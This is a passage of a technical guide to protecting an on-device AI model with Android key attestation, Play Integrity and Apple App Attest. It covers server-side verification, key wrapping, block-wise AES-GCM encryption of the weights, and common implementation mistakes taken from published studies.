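The German guideline uses classic requests to protect privacy, because the wallet's server can decrypt the tokens itself and doesn't have to contact Google whenever someone uses the wallet. The check also doesn't depend on the server being able to reach Google, but the phone still has to reach Google to get a token.

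An unstable connection or an overloaded phone can leave an honest user without a label. Google recommends retrying after increasingly long waits and tells developers to plan for an outage of the whole service. A model gate should withhold the key during an outage, because otherwise anyone could get it without being checked. Users who already have the model can keep using it if the app has stored its key safely, so an outage mainly affects new users.

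### Google's judgement or the developer's

Direct key attestation gives the developer the whole attestation record and lets them set the rules, whereas with Play Integrity, Google evaluates the evidence and gives the developer labels. Google can therefore change which phones pass without any action by the developer, as it did in May 2025.

Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* recommends Play Integrity over direct key attestation because Google deals with differences between phones and with faulty keys. For example, Play Integrity users did not have to do anything when the root certificate changed. Google also adjusts verdicts when it detects excessive activity or evidence that a key has leaked, whereas developers who check attestations on their own servers have to wait for the revocation list.

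GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* argues the opposite, calling direct key attestation a much stronger check. The project has an interest in the matter because Google's device label excludes its system, while a developer who checks key attestation can approve the system's boot keys. But its technical point about control is right, and it also reports that Play Integrity passes some cheap phones with broken key attestation. This may help those phones' owners, but the developer cannot tell their phones apart from ones with working hardware evidence.

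The guide also says that direct key attestation needs nothing from Google except the list of revoked keys. This is true of the developer's server, but phones with remote key provisioning still depend on Google for new attestation certificates. Direct attestation reduces the developer's dependence on Google at the moment of release, whereas Play Integrity needs Google's servers at that point and is subject to Google's quota.

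For controlling access to a model, the most important difference between Play Integrity and key attestation is that only key attestation shows whether the private key is in secure hardware. If a developer can use only one, key attestation is the better choice.

### When to require both

Governments differ on whether to use Play Integrity in their identity wallets, which also have to tie secrets to genuine phones. The Dutch interior ministry's (MinBZK) *Release notes v0.3.0* show that the Dutch wallet requires both key and app attestation at registration and uses Play Integrity on Android. Germany's wallet relies mainly on key attestation. Wildenhain's *EUDI Wallet & Linux Phones* quotes a ministry statement of May 2026 that the final design will omit Play Integrity if an evaluation finds no significant security benefit. BMI's *MDVM Concept*, which lists the signals the German wallet collects,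 already leaves it out. The ministry plans to use its own list of leaked keys, along with software that checks for rooting while the app runs.

A developer should consider requiring both key attestation and Play Integrity if the app comes from Google Play and the model would be expensive to lose. Key attestation covers the private key and the exact state of the phone, while Play Integrity adds Google's records of the app, the phone's recent activity and earlier abuse. The app should include the attested public key in the hash that it gives Play Integrity. Otherwise, an attacker could combine a key attestation from one phone with a verdict from another.

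On Android 13 and later, both checks depend on the phone's attestation key, so a leaked key that Google has not yet noticed could defeat both. Requiring both also turns away anyone whose phone fails either one. GrapheneOS suggests that apps could accept either check, to avoid rejecting phones with broken key attestation, but a model thief could then use whichever was easier to pass.

Key attestation alone makes more sense for an app that has to work without Google Play services or on approved alternative operating systems. Play Integrity alone may be enough for a cheap model whose developer cannot maintain a certificate verifier.

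### How many apps use it

Few Android apps use Play Integrity. MacDonald and Herwig (2026), in *AttestLens*, searched 125,421 apps collected in April 2025 for text that indicates the use of Play Integrity or SafetyNet. They first built sample apps to find text that remains when a developer disguises the code. About 90% of the apps contained neither service, ranging from 87% of popular apps to 95% of games. Play Integrity appeared in about 9% of apps with at least a million downloads and 2% of a random sample. Among banking apps with either service, three quarters had only SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January 2025.

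Of 6,281 apps with code that calls Play Integrity, 98% had such code in third-party libraries, and 27% had it only there. The most common source was Firebase Authentication, Google's login library. These libraries often protect the library maker's service, such as a login page, so their presence does not mean that the app's developer checks verdicts before releasing anything valuable.

The study used static analysis, which examines an app's code without running it, so it can count old code that never runs and cannot show whether a server checks the tokens. The study also did not look for direct key attestation or single out apps with AI models, so the share of model downloads that require attestation remains unknown.

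Google's main statistic on the benefit of Play Integrity is that apps using its features average 80% less unauthorized use than other apps. Elliott gave the figure in 2024 and Google repeated it in a later post, both times without a method, a sample size or a definition of unauthorized use. Elsewhere in the later post, Google uses "unauthorized access" for people who did not install or pay for the app through Google Play, so the figure may mostly reflect unofficial copies.

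The 80% difference is also between different apps, not the same apps before and after they adopted the service. MacDonald and Herwig found that 86% of banking apps that called Play Integrity also had code to detect rooting, compared with 52% of those that did not call it, so some of the difference could come from other defences. The figure does not measure how often people extract models.

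## Checking an Apple device with App Attest

App Attest is Apple's service for showing a developer's server that a request comes from a genuine copy of the app on genuine Apple hardware. The app creates a key pair in secure hardware, and the developer's server checks a certificate for it, as in Android key attestation. Apple judges the device on its own servers and gives the developer only the outcome, as Google does with Play Integrity.

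Apple's *DCAppAttestService* lists operations for creating a key, asking Apple to certify it and signing with it. iPhones have supported the service since iOS 14. Macs could not use App Attest before macOS 27, according to Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), although the *DCAppAttestService* page lists macOS 11. Most app extensions (parts of an app that run inside other apps) cannot use it, so if the dictation app offered its own keyboard, the main app would have to do the attesting.

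An app can check whether App Attest is available, and Apple lets developers decide what to do when it isn't. A model gate should withhold the key in that case, because a modified app could falsely report that its phone doesn't support App Attest.

### From a new key to Apple's certificate

The dictation app goes through these steps after installation:

1. The app asks App Attest for a key. The Secure Enclave creates the pair and keeps the private key. App Attest returns a hash of the public key, called the key ID, which the app saves.
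2. The app asks the key server for a challenge and receives 32 random bytes.
3. The app hashes the challenge and passes the hash and the key ID to App Attest.
4. App Attest collects data from the Secure Enclave, including a snapshot of the device's hardware properties from start-up, and sends it to Apple. Apple's server checks the data and returns an attestation.
5. The app sends the attestation and the key ID to the key server.

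Each installed copy of the app needs to attest a key only once, or once per account if several people use it. The key survives app updates, but not a reinstallation or a restored backup, and it never moves to the owner's other devices. Firefox for iOS, whose code is on Searchfox, follows the same sequence to identify itself to Mozilla's language-model service, and saves the key ID so it can skip the attestation next time.

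Apple limits how quickly it issues attestations. It recommends that an app add no more than 10 million users a day, as a developer notes in *Questions About App Attestation Rate Limiting and AppID-Level Quotas*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. This limit is far higher than Play Integrity's default quota and would easily cover the dictation app's first-day users. Requests can still fail, and the app should retry them as it would with Play Integrity.

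### The server's checks in order

Apple has no service that verifies attestations for developers, as an Apple engineer explains in another forum thread, *App Attest Validation & Request*. The key server has to do it. An attestation contains a certificate chain, a receipt and a block of authenticator data, which describes the app and the key in a format borrowed from a standard for web logins. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* sets out the checks:

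1. **Certificate chain.** The certificates must lead to Apple's App Attest root. A-SIT Plus' *iOS DeviceCheck / App Attest Deep Dive* advises servers to keep their own copy of this root and not to accept other Apple roots.
2. **Nonce.** The server calculates a value from the authenticator data and the challenge and compares it with a value in the app's certificate.
3. **Key identifier.** The hash of the public key in the certificate must equal the key ID that the app sent.
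4. **App identifier.** The authenticator data must contain the hash of the developer's team identifier, a full stop and the app's bundle identifier, for example A1B2C3D4E5.com.example.dictation. Someone who modifies the app and signs it with their own developer account will have a different team identifier.
5. **Counter.** This must be zero, because the key has not signed any requests yet.
6. **Environment.** The authenticator data shows whether the key belongs to Apple's development or production environment. A public key server should accept only production keys.
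7. **Credential identifier.** The authenticator data has its own copy of the key ID, which must match as well.

For the nonce, let *c* be the challenge, *a* the authenticator data and ‖ the joining of two strings of bytes. The server calculates:

*h* = SHA-256(*c*)

*n* = SHA-256(*a* ‖ *h*)

The value in the certificate must equal *n*. Apple signs the certificate but not the authenticator data, so this comparison ties the data to the certificate. If an attacker changes one byte of the app identifier, *a* changes and *n* no longer matches. An old attestation also fails, because it contains the hash of a different challenge.

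Correct code may fail when tested against Apple's published example. *App Attest Validation Guide sample appears internally inconsistent*, a forum post from August 2026, reports that the nonce in the example matches only if the server joins *a* to *c* instead of to *h*. Perhaps the sample app passed the challenge to App Attest without hashing it first. The key hash in the example is also wrong, apparently because someone hashed the key ID a second time. An attestation from the developer's own app on a real phone is a better test. The server should then apply one rule and reject any attestation that doesn't satisfy it.

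### Launch category and bundle version in iOS 27

Since iOS 27, the authenticator data has also included a launch category, which shows how the running copy of the app was distributed, and a bundle version, which identifies the release.

The category is 4 for an app from the App Store, 2 for one from TestFlight (Apple's service for testing unreleased apps), and 3 for one with a development signature. Category 5 covers apps that a company distributes to its own staff or to a list of registered devices. The dictation app's public key server should accept only category 4.

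This closes a gap in the environment check. TestFlight apps use the production environment, as Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* shows, so a server could not previously tell them from App Store apps. A test version might include a debugging menu that saves the decrypted model, and it would have passed every other check.

The bundle version lets the server refuse a release with a known flaw, such as one that writes the model key to a log. The server needs a list of the exact version strings the developer has shipped, because "1" and "1.0" are different strings. It also has to read the category's four bytes in the right order. The forum post's example, 01 00 00 00, means 1 if the least significant byte comes first and 16,777,216 if the most significant byte does.

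iPhone owners already had iOS 27 by October 2026, when Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27 adds scam-prevention feature to iPhone, here's how to enable it*, described one of its settings. Attestations from older systems lack both values. If the server accepts these attestations, a thief can avoid the new checks by using a phone with an older system. If it insists on the new values, it turns away everyone who has not updated, but it also gets a rough minimum version of iOS, which App Attest does not otherwise report.

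### The extra check for Macs

Mac owners can turn off protections that iPhone owners cannot. In full security mode, a Mac verifies the integrity of its operating system. System Integrity Protection stops unauthorised code from running and protects system files. Both protections are on by default, but an owner who turns off System Integrity Protection can alter the system's App Attest software.

On macOS 27, App Attest therefore gives each key an access policy that requires both protections. The Secure Enclave enforces the policy, and the certificate contains an encoded copy of it. Apple publishes the only value a server should accept for this copy and says it should never change between macOS versions. A server that doesn't compare the two could release the model key to a Mac whose owner has turned the protections off.

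On a Mac, the app identifier uses the identifier from the app's code signature instead of the bundle identifier, so a developer with an iPhone app and a Mac app may need to store two expected values.

### Signing later requests with assertions

After the attestation, the app can use its key to sign requests. Apple calls each signed request an assertion. When the dictation app needs the model key again, it gets a new challenge and prepares a block of data *d* that contains the challenge, the model's name and a public key for the reply. The assertion includes a shorter block of authenticator data, *a*. The server calculates almost the same value as before:

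*n* = SHA-256(*a* ‖ SHA-256(*d*))

The server then checks the signature on *n* with the public key it stored after the attestation. The app identifier and the challenge must match, and on iOS 27 the server should check the launch category and bundle version again. If someone substitutes their own public key in *d*, the signature check fails.

The counter must be higher than in the last assertion the server accepted. If the last accepted counter was 7, a request with 8 can pass, while another with 7 is probably a replay. A sudden jump from 8 to 5,000 is also suspicious. BMI's *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept*, written for the German wallet, suggests that big jumps could reveal a device signing for others.

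Apple says that the device makes assertions locally, without involving Apple's servers, and BMI's *6.2.2 MDVM Flow for iOS* describes them the same way. A-SIT Plus says that assertions do involve Apple's servers and treats this as a privacy problem, but Apple's account of its own service is more reliable. A developer can therefore require an assertion for every key release without running into Apple's limits.

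The drawback is that Apple does not examine the device again. An assertion shows that the same private key is still in use and which app is using it, according to iOS. If the owner jailbreaks the phone a week after the attestation, the key will still be there, and the next assertion will not directly show the jailbreak.

A-SIT Plus prefers a new attestation for each check, partly so the server doesn't have to store a key and a counter for every device. BMI chose assertions for the German wallet because frequent attestations would probably hit Apple's limits, according to BMI's *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Flows*. A model gate can require an attestation for the first release and assertions for later ones, with an occasional new attestation for a valuable model.

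### What Apple leaves out

App Attest does not directly show whether an iPhone is jailbroken. Apple says that a compromised app on a genuine, unmodified device cannot create valid assertions, but that an attacker who modifies the operating system "might bypass restrictions". Apple considers this difficult and unlikely to cause widespread fraud. That may reassure a game maker, who can tolerate a few cheats, but a single successful attack is enough to steal a model.

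The table compares the statements in an App Attest attestation with those in Android's key attestation record.

| Question | Android key attestation | App Attest |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the private key? | In the TEE or StrongBox | In the Secure Enclave |
| Is the bootloader locked? | Yes or no | No field |
| Did the system pass its start-up checks? | One of four states | No field on iOS; on a Mac, the access policy requires full security mode and System Integrity Protection |
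| Whose system is it? | A hash of the key that verified it | No field |
| Which system build is it? | A hash of the verified data | No field |
| How recent are the security fixes? | Three dates | No field |
| Which app asked? | Package name and signing certificate | Team and bundle identifiers |
| Which version of the app is it? | Version number | Bundle version, from iOS 27 |
| How did the app reach the device? | No field | Launch category, from iOS 27 |
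| Has anyone gained root since start-up? | No field | No field |

The missing security patch dates matter more than the missing bootloader field, because Apple, unlike many Android makers, does not let owners unlock the bootloader. If App Attest included patch dates, as Android's attestation does, a server could refuse phones that lack the fix for a publicly known jailbreak of an old iOS version. Instead, the server has to rely on the version number that the app reads from iOS, which a jailbroken system can falsify. Despite this weakness, BMI relies on the reported model and version, which its server checks against a list of vulnerable devices and for implausible changes between requests.

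As on Android, the app's identity depends partly on the operating system. BMI attributes the app identifier to iOS and the Secure Enclave together, and concludes that App Attest does not attest to the device's integrity. The German wallet will therefore check for rooting on iPhones too, while the app is running. The check runs on the system it examines, so someone who controls the phone can try to disable it.

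Apple supplies much of the missing information to companies that manage their employees' devices. Apple says the certificates in its Managed Device Attestation scheme can include the operating system and bootloader versions and, for Macs, the start-up security settings. Apple's *Attestation process security* explains that the Secure Enclave signs hashes of the software loaded at start-up. Apple's servers then compare the hashes with records of its official builds and include a version number only if they find a match.

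Apple may make similar comparisons before it issues an App Attest attestation, but its instructions to app developers do not mention any. Even if it does, hashes from start-up would not reveal a jailbreak that happened later. *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* (Mendes, 2026) reported a flaw in the permanent start-up code of those chips, so the start-up process itself is not safe on every device.

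An attestation also does not cover changes to the app while it is running. App Attest and Play Integrity both measure an app only at about the time it loads, as Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times*. Their prototype adds a protected area inside the running app, but it needs a recent processor feature and still relies on the operating system being sound.

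### Counting keys with the fraud metric

Apple also provides a fraud metric, which is the approximate number of keys that one device has attested for the developer's app in the past 30 days. It can help to detect a device that obtains approvals for others, but it does not identify the device.

The server gets the count by sending Apple the receipt from the attestation. Apple replies with a new receipt that contains the count. Before trusting the new receipt, the server should check Apple's signature, the app identifier, the public key, and that the receipt is no more than five minutes old. It then keeps the new receipt for its next request. Each receipt has an earliest and a latest date for that request. In Apple's example, these are one month and two months after the receipt's creation. A server that misses the later date may not be able to get the count again with that receipt.

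An honest user's count rises whenever the app has to create a new key. Apple removes App Attest keys for privacy reasons when someone reinstalls the app, restores the device from a backup or passes it on to another person. Suppose a family of four shares an iPad and each member has an account in the dictation app. With one key per account, the count is four. If they reinstall the app and all log in again, the count rises to eight.

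Apple says only that the count should be low and that developers should learn what is typical for their app. It advises against blocking users because of the metric alone. BMI objects that Apple doesn't clearly define the metric or a threshold, and that requesting the metric could help Apple track users. A-SIT Plus makes similar complaints but accepts that the metric can be worthwhile for a critical service if one device might create hundreds or thousands of attestations. A developer can learn very little from a count of eight, but reinstallation would not easily explain a count of 300.

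The count can also miss abuse. Lou, in *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, asked Apple what "compromised" device meant in its description of the metric. An engineer replied that it meant a device set up to create attestations with the genuine app and pass them to illegitimate copies elsewhere. If such a device signed for every copy with one key, its count would stay at one, and only the counter in its assertions would rise. Someone who needs only one approval to extract a model would not noticeably raise either figure.

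### Why the gate needs a second key

An App Attest key can sign but not decrypt, so unlike an attested key on Android, it cannot recover an encrypted model key. An Apple app needs a second key pair to do this. The app can create that pair in the Secure Enclave, but App Attest does not certify keys it did not create.

The app can still link the second key to the attestation. Apple's *attestKey(_:clientDataHash:completionHandler:)* describes the app supplying a hash of a single-use block of data that contains the server's challenge, so the app can also include the second public key in that block. A-SIT Plus does this in its own attestation software. Apple's certificate still does not show where the second private key is stored, so the server has to trust the genuine app to have created it in the Secure Enclave.

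## Releasing the model key to a device that passes

After a phone passes its checks, the key server sends it the model key. The phone's owner could intercept the key in transit, so the server encrypts it with a public key whose private half is in the phone's secure hardware. Only that private key can decrypt the result, called a wrapped key, so someone who copies the wrapped key from the network or the phone's storage cannot decrypt it on another machine.

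### The exchange, message by message

The dictation app gets its model key in eight steps:

1. **Challenge.** The app tells the server which model it wants. The server replies with 32 random bytes and records them with the user's account, the model's name and an expiry time.
2. **Key creation.** The app asks the phone's secure hardware for a new key pair.
3. **Attestation.** The app sends the server the public key and an attestation that covers both this key and the challenge.
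4. **Server policy.** The server marks the challenge as used, checks the attestation and decides whether this phone may have this model.
5. **Wrapping.** The server encrypts the 32-byte model key for the public key that the attestation covers. It sends back the wrapped key and a renewal date.
6. **Unwrapping.** The app uses the private key, through the secure hardware, to recover the model key.
7. **Decryption.** The app decrypts the model file into memory and then erases the model key.
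8. **Renewal.** On the renewal date, or when the developer releases a new version of the model, the app asks for a new challenge and goes through the exchange again. An Apple device can send an assertion this time instead of a new attestation.

In step 4, the server has to look up the challenge and mark it as used in a single database operation. If it does them separately, two requests that arrive together can both pass with the same challenge.

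The server needs only a few endpoints for this. According to the code on Searchfox, Mozilla's language-model service has three for Firefox on iOS: one sends challenges, one receives attestations and one receives assertions. A server that controls access to a model also has to send back a wrapped key.

A new model version can send every copy of the app back to step 1 at once. Apple recommends that the server decide when each app attests, and BMI notes that Apple may slow down requests above 100 a second. A million users would make about 278 requests a second if they all attested within an hour, and about 12 a second if they were spread over a day.

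### Wrapping the key for an Android phone

On Android, the attested key can unwrap the model key directly. With RSA, the server encrypts the 32-byte model key using OAEP, a padding method that adds randomness, so the encrypted result is different each time. A 2,048-bit RSA key produces a wrapped key of 256 bytes.

With ECDH, the server creates a key pair for this one message, turns the shared secret into an AES key and uses that to encrypt the model key. It sends the encrypted model key along with the public key from that pair, which the phone needs to calculate the same secret. The attestation record for an ECDH key should list "agree key" as the only purpose, instead of "decrypt". Google's *Android Keystore system* lists 2,048-bit RSA and P-256 ECDH among the methods that StrongBox supports.

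Android can also require the user to enter a PIN or use a fingerprint before an app uses a key. This protects the owner from a thief, but it doesn't stop the owner from copying the model. It can also lock out honest users, because Android invalidates such keys when someone turns off the screen lock, as A-SIT Plus' *Android Attestation Deep Dive* explains.

With Play Integrity, the app hashes the public key together with the challenge and the model's details. The app and server have to join these fields in the same way. Putting each field's length in front of it prevents two different requests from being joined into the same text and so having the same hash. Without the lengths, model "dictation1" in version "23" and model "dictation12" in version "3" would both become "dictation123".

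### Importing the model key into secure hardware

With ordinary wrapping, the app receives the model key in readable form. Android 9 added an alternative called secure key import, in which the secure hardware unwraps and keeps the key. Young, Willden and Salim (2018) explain in *New Keystore features keep your slice of Android Pie a little safer* that neither the app nor the operating system can read the imported key. Google Pay used the feature on Pixel 3 phones to stop attackers from intercepting some of its keys or extracting them from memory.

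The app first creates a key pair whose purpose is to unwrap imported keys, and Google recommends attesting it. The server then prepares a message in the format described in Google's *WrappedKeyEntry*:

1. The server chooses a one-off 256-bit AES key, called the transport key.
2. It writes a description of the model key, including rules for its use, such as "decrypt only, in GCM mode". GCM is a way of using AES that also detects tampering.
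3. It encrypts the model key with the transport key in GCM mode. The calculation also covers the description, so if someone changes a rule on the way, the phone will reject the message.
4. It encrypts the transport key with the phone's public key, using RSA-OAEP.

The app passes the finished message to Keystore. OAEP uses a hash function in two places, and Android uses SHA-256 in one and the older SHA-1 in the other, so a server that uses SHA-256 for both will create messages the phone cannot open.

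The server must also check that the attested key pair can only unwrap imported keys. If the pair could also decrypt ordinary data, someone who controlled the operating system could use it to recover the transport key, and with that the model key. The server cannot check the model key itself after the import, because Android does not attest symmetric keys, only key pairs.

Secure import suits small models better than large ones because, if the model key never leaves the secure hardware, the whole model has to pass through that hardware. At the StrongBox speed that Blessing and colleagues measured, even a 5 MiB model would take about 15 seconds. The TEE may be faster, but the developer would have to measure its speed on both cheap and expensive phones.

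A developer could instead import a small AES key and use it only to unwrap the model key. That avoids the delay but puts the model key back in the app's memory, so it offers little more than ordinary wrapping. Secure import also depends on the phone's hardware. Young and colleagues wrote that only some Android 9 devices supported it. An app can check for support by trying to create the right kind of key pair.

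Even for a small model, secure import protects the key better than the weights, because the secure hardware returns the decrypted weights to the app. An attacker who controls Android could have the phone decrypt the whole model, then save and publish the weights without obtaining the 32-byte key.

### Naming a separate key on Apple devices

An Apple app needs a separate Secure Enclave key to unwrap the model key, because its App Attest key can only sign. Apple's *Protecting keys with the Secure Enclave* lists two limits on such keys. They must be P-256 elliptic-curve keys, so the server has to use key agreement rather than RSA. The Secure Enclave also cannot import a key created elsewhere, so Apple has no counterpart to secure import, and the model key has to enter the app's memory.

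Encrypting data through key agreement in this way is called ECIES. pkg.go.dev's *enclave* (2026) documents a software package that follows much the same steps as the ECDH method on Android. The package turns the shared secret into an AES key with the HKDF function, whereas Apple's built-in method uses a function from the X9.63 standard. The app and the server have to use the same function, or unwrapping will fail. With Apple's method, the wrapped key is 113 bytes: 65 for the server's one-off public key, 32 for the encrypted model key and 16 for a tag that reveals tampering.

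The app then links the separate key to its attestation by hashing the public half together with the App Attest challenge. If someone substitutes another public key, the value the server calculates will not match the one in Apple's certificate. At renewal, the app can specify the same public key, or a new one, in the data it signs with an assertion.

A-SIT Plus calls this method "emulated" key attestation. It ties the public key to the attestation but does not prove that the private key is in the Secure Enclave. In the Apple forum thread *way to attest that a Secure Enclave key is hardware-bound on macOS*, a developer asked for a way to prove this. An Apple engineer who signs as Quinn answered that the server receives only the public key, and a public key from the Enclave looks like any other.

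Quinn described "an indirect chain of trust" instead. Developers who trust that neither their app nor the operating system has been compromised can be reasonably sure that the app supplied a Secure Enclave key. App Attest helps check for such compromise, but it can miss a jailbreak.

This gap has a limited effect on a model gate. Someone who controls the operating system could make the app use a software key, then unwrap the model key on another computer. But even with a Secure Enclave key, the same person could wait for the genuine app to unwrap the model key and read it from memory. A Secure Enclave key mainly protects the wrapped key in storage and on the network.

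### A 2 GiB model in 128 blocks

The dictation app's model is 2 GiB, or 2³¹ bytes. The developer divides it into blocks of 16 MiB, or 2²⁴ bytes, which gives 2⁷ = 128 blocks, and encrypts each block separately with AES-GCM under the same 32-byte model key.

For block number *i*, let *P* be the readable weights, *N* a 12-byte number called the nonce, and *A* some associated data that is not secret but that nobody should be able to change. With the model key *K*, encryption produces the ciphertext *C* and a 16-byte tag *T*:

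(*Cᵢ*, *Tᵢ*) = AES-GCM(*K*, *Nᵢ*, *Pᵢ*, *Aᵢ*)

The phone recalculates the tag when it decrypts the block. If the key, the nonce, the associated data or even one bit of the ciphertext is wrong, the result will not match the stored tag and the app should discard the block. The 128 tags add 2,048 bytes to the file.

An app should not use any decrypted data until it has checked the tag. If the developer encrypted the model as a single piece, the app would have to decrypt all 2 GiB before it could detect a single damaged byte, and might have to download the whole file again. If the developer encrypts the model in 16 MiB blocks instead, the app can replace a damaged block in about 1.3 seconds over a 100-megabit connection.

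A nonce must never repeat under the same key. If two blocks shared a nonce, anyone with both ciphertexts could work out how the two sets of weights differed, and might be able to forge tags. The developer can use the block number, from 0 to 127, as the nonce. This is safe only if each version of the model has a new key, because otherwise block 0 of the next version would use the same key and nonce as block 0 of the current one.

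The associated data contains the model's name, its version and the total number of blocks. If someone cuts a 128-block file to 100 blocks and changes its header to match, the app will put "100" in the associated data where the developer put "128", and every tag check will fail.

Decrypting 2 GiB at the speed of Verma's sample code would take about two minutes and 40 seconds. Most modern phone processors have special instructions for AES, so a library that uses them should be much faster. The app needs only one 16 MiB buffer for encrypted data, but the decrypted weights still take up 2 GiB of memory.

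### One model key or a million

Because the server wraps the model key separately for each phone, every phone receives a different message even when they all use the same model key. A million RSA-wrapped keys come to 256 MB. Giving each phone its own model key would mean encrypting the whole file a million times, because a file encrypted with one key does not open with another:

1,000,000 × 2 GiB = 2,000,000 GiB ≈ 1.9 PiB

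A developer could also divide the users into groups and give each group its own key and file. The table compares these choices for a million phones.

| | One model key | 100 model keys | One model key per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted files | 2 GiB | 200 GiB | 1.9 PiB |
| Phones whose file one leaked key opens | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Phones that end up with the same weights | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

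A million downloads transfer about 1.9 PiB in every case. If each phone gets its own file, however, the delivery network cannot reuse a cached copy, so the developer's systems have to encrypt and supply every file. They can create each file on request and delete it afterwards, which saves storage but does not reduce the work of encrypting and supplying the files.

Separate model keys do let the developer tell which phone or group a published key came from. But a thief can avoid being traced by publishing the decrypted weights instead. One model key for each version, with a separately wrapped copy for each phone, is therefore the sensible choice for most developers.

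### Where the key and the weights are readable

The table shows the path of the model key and the weights from the developer's computer to the running app, on the assumption that the app erases the model key promptly and never writes the decrypted weights to storage.

| Stage | Where the model key is readable | Where the weights are readable |
|---|---|---|
| The developer encrypts the model | The developer's computer | The developer's computer |
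| The phone downloads the file | The key server | Nowhere on the network or the phone |
| The server wraps the model key | The key server's memory | Nowhere on the phone |
| The wrapped key travels to the phone | Nowhere on the network or the phone | Nowhere on the phone |
| The phone unwraps the key in the ordinary way | The app's memory | Nowhere on the phone |
| The phone uses secure import instead | Only in the secure hardware | Nowhere on the phone |
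| The app decrypts the file | The app's memory, or only in the secure hardware after an import | The app's memory, 16 MiB more with each block |
| The model runs | Nowhere on the phone, or only in the secure hardware after an import | The app's memory, all 2 GiB |
| The app closes | Nowhere on the phone, or only in the secure hardware after an import | Nowhere, once the app or the system has erased the memory |

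The weights remain readable for as long as the model is loaded, even if the model key is readable for only a few seconds. Erasing the key quickly is still worthwhile, because a 32-byte key is far easier to send to someone than 2 GiB of weights.

On Android, the private key that decrypts the model key is better protected than the model key or the model itself. According to the Android Open Source Project, the ordinary system stores the private key only in encrypted form, and only the KeyMint program can read it.

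Researchers are also trying to protect keys inside the app. Joia Neto and colleagues tested their protected area by decrypting media there, and measured about a tenth of the overhead of using a separate process. The rest of the app could not read the secrets, even if an attacker had compromised it. But the protected area would help only against a bug in the dictation app, not against an owner who controls the system. To keep the weights from that owner, an isolated component would have to both decrypt and run the model.

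### Offline use, expiry and withdrawal

To work offline, the app can store the encrypted model and the wrapped model key on the phone, and have the secure hardware unwrap the key at each start. The stored files are useless on another phone because the private key cannot leave this one. They also become useless if the owner unlocks the bootloader, since Android then wipes or disables the keys.

However, the server does not check the phone again. If the owner later gains root by exploiting a bug in the running system, the private key survives and the phone can still unwrap the model key. A developer can limit how long such a phone keeps access by giving the wrapped key a renewal date, perhaps 30 days away. The app then works offline on a two-week trip but must pass a new check about once a month.

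Android lets a key have that expiry date, but the operating system will probably have to enforce it, because the secure hardware usually has no secure clock. An owner with root could set the phone's clock back or remove the check. On Apple devices, the app has to compare the dates itself.

Limiting how many times the phone's private key can be used can give stronger protection. An Android attestation record has a field called usageCountLimit, and the server can require it to be set to 1 and to appear in the hardwareEnforced list. After unwrapping the model key once, the app needs a new key pair and a new attestation, so it cannot unwrap a stored copy again offline. Some phones cannot enforce the limit in hardware, and the limit does not stop someone from copying the model key during its one permitted use.

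Renewal dates and use limits apply to the wrapped key, not to the 32-byte model key inside it, which will always decrypt the file it was used to encrypt. To make an old model key useless for future downloads, the developer has to encrypt the model again under a new key, and everyone who needs the new file has to download 2 GiB.

The developer cannot recall weights that someone has already copied. The server can stop renewing a suspicious phone's key and send the genuine app a command to delete its files, but this protects only the next version of the model.

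Honest users can also lose keys when iOS offloads an app, which removes the app to save space but keeps its data. In the Apple forum thread *Issue with DCAppAttestService for offloaded app*, the Apple engineer Argun Tekant confirms that App Attest keys can stop working after the user reinstalls such an app. He advises creating and attesting a new key. The dictation app should do the same whenever unwrapping fails, instead of repeatedly trying the old wrapped key. Apple also advises that the server should not reject a known user's new key outright or cancel the old one immediately.

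### Mistakes that void the gate

The server should wrap the model key only for a public key that it has matched to the attestation. If the attestation does not cover the public key, an attacker can take a genuine attestation from an unmodified phone and send it with a public key of their own. Every attestation check then passes, and the server encrypts the model key for the attacker.

A challenge doesn't prevent replay if the server accepts it twice or lets the app choose it. The owner can then save a good attestation, tamper with the phone or the app, and send the saved attestation. For Play Integrity, BMI also suggests rejecting a token if its timestamp is more than about five minutes off.

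If the app checks the attestation itself, a modified copy can skip the check or report that it passed. A modified copy can also bypass the check if the model key is already on the phone and the app only needs permission to use it.

If the check ends in an error, the server should refuse to release the key, because an attacker can cause errors on purpose. It should also record the specific reason, as A-SIT Plus recommends. Apple suggests giving limited access to users who fail a check. A developer could offer these users a less valuable model or process their speech on its own server, but should not send them the key to the protected model.

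Developers made many of these mistakes with SafetyNet attestation, which Google introduced in March 2015 and later replaced with Play Integrity. In November 2017, the Android Developers Blog (2017) listed common errors and warned that they could give developers "a false sense of security". *SafetyNOT* (Ibrahim, Imran and Bianchi, 2021) later measured how common such errors were.

The researchers searched the code of 163,773 Android apps for a string that common obfuscation leaves unchanged. They ran each matching app on a Pixel 3a for about ten seconds, while software tapped and swiped at random, and found that 62 apps called SafetyNet. They examined these apps by hand and found that none used the service entirely correctly and many had more than one fault.

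| Mistake | Apps, out of 62 | Effect on a model gate |
|---|---|---|
| The app checks the result itself | 32 (52%) | A modified app can skip the check |
| The app continues after an error | 20 (32%) | A phone without an attestation gets access |
| The app attests only at first launch | 14 (23%) | The owner can tamper with the phone after passing |
| The app creates the challenge | 11 (18%) | An old attestation can pass again |
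| The server's checks are incomplete | 11 (18%) | A modified copy of the app may pass |
| The app sends only part of the result | 4 (6%) | Anyone can change "failed" to "passed" |
| The app's access key for SafetyNet is missing or wrong | 2 (3%) | Attestation never works |
| The app relies on Google's test service | 1 (2%) | The answer has no signature to check |

Ten restaurant apps had the same fault because they shared a third-party library that checked the result on the phone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that libraries do this because their makers have no access to each app's server. Google's sample app also checked results on the phone, and developers may have copied it. Two apps were missing an access key, even though this was the first error on Google's 2017 list. One of them was a PayPal app with more than 100 million downloads.

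The server for the messaging app TextNow rejected a wrong challenge and a changed signature, but it did not properly check the hash of the developer's signing certificate. So it accepted a modified copy of the app that the researchers had signed with their own key. The app also attested only at first launch.

The team then tried to defeat the checks in apps that changed their behaviour when SafetyNet reported tampering, and succeeded with 16 of them, or 84%. The paper's introduction gives the total as 21 apps, but its results give 19, which fits the percentage. The researchers assumed that SafetyNet always reported the phone's state correctly, so these failures came from how developers used it.

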